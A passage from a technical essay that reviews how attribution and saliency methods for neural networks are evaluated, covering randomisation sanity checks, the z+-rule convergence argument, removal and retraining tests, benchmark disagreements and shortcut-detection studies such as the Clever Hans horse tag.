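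The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, with rank correlation higher than SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP that first rewrites the network as the difference of two convex functions. It reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps from before and after VGG-16's last three layers were randomised, but an SSIM of only about 0.5.

Cosine similarity is a particularly bad choice for RISE. RISE scores are never negative and have a high background level, so almost any two maps have a cosine similarity close to 1. The maps (1, 0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 1) rank three pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average from each map changes the similarity to −1. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested explanations of a vision transformer for medical images, RISE maps kept a cosine similarity close to 1 after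 full randomisation, even though the ranking of the patches changed.

Masking methods can be expected to respond to changes in any layer, because they use only the network's outputs, and every layer can affect those. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a masking method that explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. For a bee and a fly, shuffling the weights of the top layer reduced the rank correlation to 0.09, but shuffling one of the other layers by itself left it at 0.92. The high correlation could be due to a fault in the method, or that layer might matter little for this pair of images.

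### Why positive-only rules ignore the later layers

The z⁺-rule, the version of LRP that ignores negative contributions, has a problem whichever similarity measure is used. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains the problem using matrix multiplication.

Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. We can put the shares for one layer in a matrix. With two units per layer, it might be:

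| | From upper unit 1 | From upper unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower unit 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To lower unit 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the top layer's unit 1 stands for "cat" and unit 2 for "dog". An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on unit 1, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on unit 2. If every layer has the same shares, the relevance spreads like this:

| Layers crossed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" |
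|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the relevance again, and after five layers the explanations for different classes are practically the same. If the logit for "cat" is 10 and the logit for "dog" is 2, the "cat" map has five times the total relevance of the "dog" map. But people normally rescale maps before drawing them, which removes that difference too.

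The last row contains the two columns of the product of five matrices. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another is a *rank-1* matrix, and we can write it as C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. Multiplying it by any vector v gives

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The vector v is the relevance that arrives from the later layers, and it affects the map only through the single number γᵀv. The later layers, which distinguish cat from dog, can therefore make the map brighter or dimmer, or flip its sign, but they can't move the highlighted area.

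Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as more are multiplied together. They assume that the individual matrices converge to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are at right angles. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the product's columns with mixtures of the old ones. Each mixture points in a direction between the columns it combines, so the widest angle between columns can't grow, and the assumptions ensure that it shrinks to zero.

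A real network has a limited number of layers, so it matters how quickly the columns converge. In a simulation with matrices of about the same sizes as VGG-16's, Sixt and colleagues found that seven multiplications were enough to make the columns indistinguishable at the computer's precision. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each unit passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood.

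Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Suppose each upper unit passes 2 to its counterpart below and −1 to the other unit. Then "cat" becomes (2, −1) and then (5, −4), while "dog" becomes (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). The scores grow, but the two maps remain easy to tell apart.

### The experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested many backward methods on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with six layers. They made three comparisons:

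- They drew one map for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class. With the converging methods, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. With the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They randomised the weights from the last layer downwards. The methods fell into the same two groups, and the converging ones kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random.
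- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors and ran each rule backwards from there. For nearly all the modified rules, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

In one extreme case, the z⁺-rule on VGG-16 produced maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that looked the same for a single photograph. After rescaling, the L1 distance between them was less than 0.0004.

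The failing methods included deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the z⁺-rule after ReLU layers, and the αβ-rule at its most common setting of α = 2 and β = 1. That setting allows negative shares, but evidently too few to prevent the failure. Raising α to 5 and β to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. Guided backpropagation failed too, because it also applies a ReLU to the gradient itself. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were random.

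DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate, but a negative weight can turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues prevented this, DeepLIFT converged as well. This is good evidence that their explanation is right.

LRP's basic z-rule also avoids this convergence, but the paper doesn't count it as a modified rule because on ReLU networks it equals gradient × input, and products of gradients don't converge in this way.

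Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem partly because nobody knows what the correct map is, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. They also suggest that because the standard image collections mostly show one object per photograph, a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

### Do mixed rules fix it?

When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps produced by the usual mix of LRP rules did change, but mostly in the brightness of whole areas rather than in the fine structure within them. The z-rule carries class information down through the top layers, but the convergence starts again in the convolutional layers, where the αβ-rule is used.

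A mixed map could therefore highlight the animal the network was using but the wrong part of it, such as the fur instead of the ears. The recipe helped even less on ResNet-50, which averages over the whole image before its final layer. Every location therefore starts with the same relevance vector, and the convolutions below overlap enough to blend the locations.

*Contrastive LRP* computes a second map for all the other classes and subtracts it from the first. In the example above, subtracting "dog" from "cat" after five layers leaves about (0.002, −0.002). This difference depends on the class, but it is small because the two maps are nearly equal, and rescaling can make it look like a strong signal. Sixt and colleagues conclude that neither remedy solves the underlying problem, and suggest passing back negative relevance as DeepLIFT does.

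### Is the task to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit, and a random network will also respond mainly to it. The two networks' saliency maps could then look alike even if the method describes both networks correctly.

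They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete images. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

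Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the network trained on the pairs, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

This shows that guided backpropagation depends on some of the network's weights, but not that it depends on those in the later layers. Their random networks had random weights throughout, so a method that depended only on the early layers could pass. They also present example maps rather than similarity scores for many images. Their objection is a good one against the MNIST results, but it doesn't affect the proof about the z⁺-rule, which holds for any image.

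Padmanabhan and colleagues tested four methods on three object detectors and concluded that passing the randomisation test depends more on the detector than on the method. For example, guided backpropagation removes negative signals only at ReLUs, so it behaves like the plain gradient in EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs. With Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised the SSIM even though the highlighted area had moved. The study used only 15 images, and part of the scoring was done by eye.

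Results for images may not apply to text either. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran integrated gradients on a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews. After randomisation, the median similarity to the original explanations was close to zero, whether or not they multiplied by the input. They think this is because a word has no visible outline for the multiplication to copy. They also add up hundreds of scores to get one per token, and positive and negative scores cancel. But they used cosine similarity for text and SSIM for images. By rank correlation, their image explanations changed just as completely, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure.

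### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues, most of whom helped to develop LRP, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A method that assigned fresh random scores every time would explain nothing but do almost perfectly, because its maps would have a covariance of about zero and so an SSIM close to zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, so the test may favour gradient methods partly because their maps are noisy.

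They also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in the blurring test. Removal tests such as blurring have their own problems, so this doesn't settle which ranking is right, but at least one of the two tests must be a poor guide to quality.

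Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after someone randomises the model's top layers. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should score near zero before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose one input to a unit is ten times as large as another, and both get random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero. When the larger input contributes positively, the smaller one contributes at least as much only about 3% of the time.

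In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections that carry a signal around a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP map also hardly changed, which seems right given how similar the outputs were.

*Playing the Network Backward*, which describes LRP as a game played along routes through the network, adds that maps can look alike even when the calculation behind them has changed, because a map records only how much weight reaches each pixel. Comparing the full distributions of routes separated trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps were similar. This comparison is useful for studying LRP's rules, but someone who sees only the map still can't tell the two networks apart.

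These arguments explain why the maps might remain somewhat similar, but they aren't an adequate defence of the z⁺-rule. The comparison between a cat map and a dog map uses the trained network, so objections to randomised networks don't apply to it. An SSIM close to 1 between maps for different classes is also far more similarity than shared low-level features should produce.

### Repairing the test

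*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, *Smooth MPRT*, reduces noise in the maps before comparing them, by averaging the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image for both the trained and the randomised network. It also starts randomising at the input, so that the trained lower layers can't keep passing up the same information. Gradient methods did worse under this test, while the scores for guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explains only a small part of it.

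*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

test score = (ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. If three quarters of the pixels start in one bin and a quarter in another, the entropy is 0.56. If randomisation then spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the test score is about 1.5. A method that assigns pixels random scores gets a test score of about 0, because its maps are equally disordered before and after randomisation.

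This repair has a flaw too, because entropy doesn't depend on where the highlight is. If randomisation moved the highlight from the cat to the dog without changing its size or brightness, the entropy would stay the same and the method would get 0, although its map had changed completely.

The repaired test changed the rankings considerably, and guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient. Random scores did worse than under the original test, as they should, but were not always last. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the repaired versions came first in all 16 settings, sometimes by as little as 0.001, and no test scored above 0.74 out of 1.

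They found that the maps from every method they tried, including the z⁺-rule, changed at least somewhat, so all the methods pass if any change counts. This is compatible with the results of Sixt and colleagues, because the z⁺-rule does depend on the early layers, and randomising those layers will change its maps.

Another improvement is to measure how similar the maps of two random networks are, which gives some idea of how much similarity comes from the input and the network's design alone. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for a weather-forecasting network, randomised all the weights at once in five different ways. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the trained network's map resembled the random networks' maps less than those maps resembled one another. The study compared the maps using Pearson's correlation instead of Spearman's, because the many scores close to zero would have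 raised Spearman's without showing any meaningful similarity.

### What a pass or a failure tells you

A map that stays the same when the later layers or the chosen class change can't explain why the network predicted "cat" instead of "dog", but it may still show which parts of the image the early layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues think that could be enough for some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local details are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

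Partial similarity is harder to interpret. *FedXCrop* (2026), which explains a classifier of crop diseases, reports that SmoothGrad maps had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifier was randomised, and 0.81 after the last feature block was randomised as well. For Grad-CAM maps, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.37. The study calls SmoothGrad's result a partial failure and advises caution about its high scores for locating diseased spots. That seems sensible, but Binder and colleagues' arguments imply that even a faithful method should show some similarity, and nobody knows how much.

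Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative, so a pass shows less than a failure does. A method can even pass with the sign of every score wrong. If we reverse the sign of every score a method produces, the pixels that helped the prediction most appear to have hurt it most, but the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation stays the same. The reversed method therefore passes whenever the original does.

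## Does removing the highlighted features change the prediction?

A removal test can catch a method that gets every sign wrong, which a randomisation test can't. If the highlighted pixels matter to the network, hiding them should lower its output more than hiding other pixels would. Many claims that one attribution method is more faithful than another rest on some version of this test.

### Deletion, insertion and their text versions

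The RISE paper compared attribution methods using the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion replaces features with a fill value, such as black, a few per cent at a time from the highest-ranked down. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's output as features are removed or restored, so a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

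Suppose four patches contribute 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to an output of 1. Removing them in that order lowers the output from 1 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives a deletion score of 0.25. The opposite order gives 0.75, and random orders average 0.5. Many studies run both orders and report the difference, which is 0.5 here. The "removal gap" in the AttnLRP tests is one example of this measure.

When the output is a simple sum, the insertion score is always 1 minus the deletion score, so one test is enough. When evidence is redundant, the two tests can give conflicting results. Here are the scores for the two smoke detectors and a useless third input, i₃.

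| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| i₁, i₂, i₃ | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| i₁, i₃, i₂ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| i₃, i₁, i₂ | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A ranking must put both detectors ahead of i₃ to do well on deletion, but it only has to put one of them first to do well on insertion.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two one-step versions in 2020. Both start from a short list of words that the attribution ranks highest:

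comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the chosen words

sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the chosen words alone

A model might give a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If removing the word "wonderful" lowers the probability to 0.4, the comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the probability is 0.8 for "wonderful" alone, the sufficiency is 0.1. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

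Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found that RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.28 for DeepLIFT and ε-LRP. But DeepLIFT and ε-LRP had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that smooth maps, such as RISE's, suit insertion, while sharper maps suit deletion. Its own masking method resembles RISE but measures statistical dependence instead of taking an average. When a finer grid of masks made the method's maps sharper, deletion improved from about 0.097 to 0.090, while insertion worsened from about 0.40 to 0.34. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. This is reasonable, though deletion is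 also the test on which the paper's own method did best.

### Lost evidence or damage?

The output can fall because the network has lost evidence, or because the fill has turned the image into something the network can't handle. The curve looks the same in both cases. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the network's prediction for an image of a flatworm changed to "crossword puzzle" once patches were missing. This test would count that change as a success for whichever method had chosen the patches.

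Removing features in random order is a useful check. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They compared four ways of removing patches. The "black" and "white" fills lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Attention masking leaves the patches out of the transformer's calculation, so it needs no fill. These are the deletion scores for a random order and the two best methods, both of which use gradients.

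| How patches were removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The scores of the two methods hardly change from row to row. The random order's score changes a lot, and with black patches it is almost as good as those of the best methods. A network with no information about the image would give each of three classes a probability of about 1/3, so a score of 0.355 suggests that confidence collapsed almost as soon as the first black patches appeared, wherever they were. Anyone who tested only with black patches would conclude that no method was much use.

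The choice of class matters too. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, but a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score with attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Much of its lead seems to have come from knowing which class to explain. (The averaged version also ignored the signs of the gradients, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

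They warn that the result can also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one, but they didn't measure either effect. The choice of class could have a large effect here, because the model was right on only 57% of the test scans.

### Retraining after each removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) deals with the damage by retraining. Its test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images containing the fill, any drop in accuracy should be due to the lost information.

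The test requires a lot of computation: with five networks trained for each method at each level of removal, comparing ten methods at five levels would take 250 training runs. But it worked as intended on artificial data in which only a quarter of the features were informative. When the uninformative features were removed first, following a deliberately bad ranking, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone.

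On photographs, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) similarly found that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random when they removed 90% of the pixels in three image collections.

This is weaker evidence against the attributions than it seems, because ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the original. Suppose a network relies entirely on the first smoke detector, i₁, and ignores the second, i₂. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to i₁. If we remove i₁ from the data, the new network learns to use i₂ and is just as accurate, so the attribution scores badly on ROAR even though it was correct. ROAR measures whether an attribution has found all the useful information in the data, including information the original network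 may never have used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that when features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

Cai and colleagues describe another problem, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it leaves pixels with strongly negative scores in the image, and these are often part of the object. For example, a feature might add 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for the only other class. If the logits were equal before, the probability of "kite" drops from 0.5 to 0.27, and an attribution that explains the probability will correctly give the feature a negative score. But a new network can still use the feature to recognise kites, especially once the stronger evidence is gone.

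They suggest keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest, which tests whether the attribution found enough of what the network uses, not whether it found everything. Instead of retraining the whole network, they briefly adjust only its final layer, which is about 100 times as fast. Integrated gradients then came first on all three collections. On ImageNet, the gap between keeping and removing the features that integrated gradients ranked highest was 21.5 with a ResNet50 but only 3.3 with a Swin transformer, where its ranking was barely distinguishable from a random one.

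### Filling the gaps less conspicuously

Another weakness of retraining is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. If a map outlines the kite accurately, blacking out the pixels it ranks highest leaves a kite-shaped hole, which a new network can learn to recognise.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, make removed pixels harder to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, then add a little noise because a smooth patch would stand out. A pixel between neighbours of 4 and 8 might become 6.2, for example. To test the method, they trained a second network to tell filled pixels from original ones, which it did much less accurately than when the fill was a fixed value.

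With this fill, they compared eight attribution methods on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The results with and without retraining were similar enough that they skipped retraining. They call this test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

However, filling in pixels from their neighbours may restore some of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove. Jia and colleagues think this is why the ranking of their wafer classifiers changed when they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. The attention-based map for one transformer had the best (lowest) deletion score with zeros, 0.221. Its score rose to 0.693 with blurring, and a ResNet18 did best with 0.559. The transformer's map picked out small, compact defects, which may still be recognisable when blurred.

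Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, try to remove the evidence without leaving a visible gap. Their method has three steps:

1. Make an altered copy of the whole input by changing every feature slightly, in whatever direction raises the network's error most.
2. Make the changes just large enough that the network does no better than chance on the copy.
3. Copy the altered values into the original input, but only for the features that the attribution ranks highest. Then do the same for the lowest-ranked features and compare the loss of accuracy.

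With a random ranking, removing the highest-ranked features first should give the same result as removing the lowest-ranked first, so any difference must come from the values that fill in for the removed features. By this check, AIM was generally less biased than zeros or interpolation. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the attribution methods ranked similarly under both removal orders. AIM was the most consistent of the three fills in 30 of 48 settings, but in only 5 of the 9 that used images.

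The best attribution method also depends on which of the three fills is used. In this table, "size only" means the signs of the scores are ignored, and EEG is a recording of electrical activity in the brain.

| Data | Zeros | Interpolation | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Smoothed Grad-CAM++ |
| Sound waves | Integrated gradients (size only) | Integrated gradients (size only) | Gradient (size only) |
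| Sound spectrograms | SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad (size only) |
| EEG, by electrode | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad (squared) |
| EEG, over time | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input (size only) | SmoothGrad (squared) |
| EEG, by frequency | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | Gradient |

The method that scores best on AIM is never the one that scores best on either of the other two tests. For five of the six kinds of data, a plain or smoothed gradient scores best on AIM, possibly for a mathematical reason. Changing feature i by a small amount ε in the harmful direction raises the error by about ε times the size of the gradient for that feature, so AIM roughly measures whether a ranking matches the size of the gradient. The match isn't exact, because AIM takes ten steps instead of one, but gradient methods start with an advantage.

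### When the test resembles the method

Replacing deleted pixels with zeros similarly favors methods that use a baseline of zeros. RISE is the clearest case of a method that resembles its test. The *RISE* paper introduced the deletion and insertion scores along with the method, partly to avoid relying on human judgement. Both RISE and the deletion test replace pixels with a fill value and measure the output. If the output is a sum of separate effects and both use the same fill, RISE with unlimited masks gives the best possible ranking for deletion, so its good scores on this test, though real, are to be expected.

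The same applies to Cai and colleagues' results. They filled the removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses. They also had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do best, and when it did, they took this result as a sign that their tests work.

Jia and colleagues use RISE as a control. They had paired each of their four networks with a method suited to its design, so a difference in scores could come from the network or the method. Applying RISE to all four rules out the method as a source of difference. On the wafers, RISE's deletion scores were low and similar for all four networks, so they conclude that the specialised methods caused the differences in the earlier scores.

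But RISE did worse on their second dataset, photographs of manufactured objects that the networks had to classify as good or defective. Its deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and the specialised method beat it on three of the four networks. Finer masks didn't solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the networks classify blanked-out patches as defects. Almost every mask would then produce a high probability of "defective", and the map would be mostly noise. Jia and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, RISE can't serve as a neutral reference without a check that its masks suit the data.

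With LRP, the circularity comes from choosing the rules. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) explain networks that identify a cell's type from its gene activity. They compared attribution methods by the gap between the results of removing the least relevant genes first and removing the most relevant first.

| Method | C2S (Pythia-410M) | C2S (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
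|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rule | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They chose LRP because it had the largest gap on every network, then used the same score to choose the combination of LRP rules for each network. The winning attention rule differs between the two C2S models. Because they used the score to choose the rules, it is no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful, though this is a sensible way to get maps that do well on the test. The comparison also favors LRP if the competing methods don't get the same tuning. Tuning is unlikely to explain LRP's large lead on two of the networks, but it could matter on the first network, where the lead is small.

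Rezaei Jafari and colleagues provide better evidence in another part of the study, using a network that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. They disabled the input that identifies the altered gene. The relevance LRP had assigned to this input correlated well with the resulting changes in output (rank correlation 0.814).

A high removal score doesn't guarantee that the ranking came from an explanation. Cai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang, who optimized the score directly by searching for the order of removal that changed the prediction most.

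### How far the tests disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called LATEC, the largest comparison described here. It scores 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, 11 of which are meant to measure faithfulness. It doesn't include RISE. These are some of the ranks on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Average of all 11 |
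|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 7.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| LRP | 11 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 4 | 12 | 8.0 |

LRP ranks first on one faithfulness test and second to last on another, so a researcher could argue for or against it by choosing which test to use.

Klein and colleagues also checked, for nine combinations of dataset and network, whether the 11 metrics agreed about a method's rank more than random rankings would. For DeepLIFT and LRP, the metrics agreed better than chance in only two of the nine combinations. They did so in six for DeepSHAP and in all nine for Expected Gradients. Expected Gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

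Some of the disagreement has a pattern. The top six methods on ROAD are the three that produce coarse maps from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM, and the three based on attention, and none of them is in the top five on deletion. This fits *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which found that ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve the map's score.

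Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much their results differ alongside the average rank. This makes it harder to pick a test that favors one method. But most of the 11 metrics measure how the output responds when parts of the input are changed, so they could share the same fault, and averaging wouldn't remove it. The average also depends on which metrics the benchmark includes. I trust DeepSHAP's high rank more than the exact order of the methods in the middle.

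### Intervening inside the network

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to leave the text unchanged and alter the network's internal activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with the small language model GPT-2 in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity in one layer as a long list of features, most of which are inactive for any given text.

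They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and scored the features with SHAP. They used the standard DeepSHAP software to compute the scores for the nonlinear probe. Then they increased each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

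| | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, nonlinear probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP's two correlations with size were weak but statistically significant, and neither of its correlations with direction was distinguishable from zero. On the nonlinear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with each other much more strongly, at 0.42 to 0.80.

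However, SHAP scores features by their effect on the probe, whereas the interventions test their effect on GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that has no effect on GPT-2's next-word prediction, so SHAP could do badly on this test even if its scores were exactly right for the probe. For the linear probe, the Shapley values are exact.

The poor result for direction may also come from averaging. In a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. Over many sentences the positive and negative differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average score means very little. The weights predicted direction much better, and SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better, though by less. The study gives good reason not to use averaged SHAP scores from a probe to decide which features to adjust in a language model, but it is weaker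 evidence about whether SHAP explains the model it is applied to.

### Training networks on masked inputs

Removal would be a fairer test if the network had learned to handle missing features. Hsieh and colleagues mention a 2025 method, F-Fidelity, that fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs before the test. Random masks don't depend on any attribution, so their shapes can't reveal the answer, as the shapes of the regions ROAR removes can.

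Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build masking into training from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text in which a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all. To score an input token, they replace it with the mask token and measure the drop in the logit. They credit earlier work with adding masking through fine-tuning.

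They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes. *Validity* means that the model's training included that kind of intervention. A black patch on an MRI scan fails the second condition, while a mask token in Steerling-8B meets it.

The approach can explain a model that someone else has already trained only by changing that model. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison reflects all of Steerling-8B's interpretability features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

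Masked training also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If either of two words in a prompt is enough to produce the prediction, masking them one at a time still gives both a score of 0. Those scores correctly predict the effect of masking one word, but not of masking both. A model that has learned to reconstruct missing words can also guess many of them from context, so masking "York" in "New York" might hardly change the output, even if the model relies on the word whenever it is there.

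## Do attributions find features known to matter?

Researchers can test attributions without damaging the input, as removal tests must, by taking a model that relies on a known feature and checking whether its attributions point to that feature. They usually plant the feature themselves, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA motifs, but the most famous such feature was found by accident.

### The horse and the tag

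*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of many small image patches. Both classified the PASCAL VOC photographs accurately. For a photograph of a horse, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed these tags in the collection of almost 10,000 images.

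They then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

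The edits prove that the classifier used the tag. The researchers used the map only to decide where to look, and we can't tell from one success how often LRP would also highlight a tag that doesn't affect a model's prediction.

### A watermark with nothing to say

Clark and colleagues tested exactly that, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a pale, translucent logo to the top of some photographs and trained three groups of small convolutional networks:

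- For the *linked* networks, the logo was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- For the *unlinked* networks, it was on half of each.
- The *unmarked* networks never saw it in training.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Networks | Tested with logo on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with logo on half of each | Tested with no logo |
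|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unlinked | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unmarked | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

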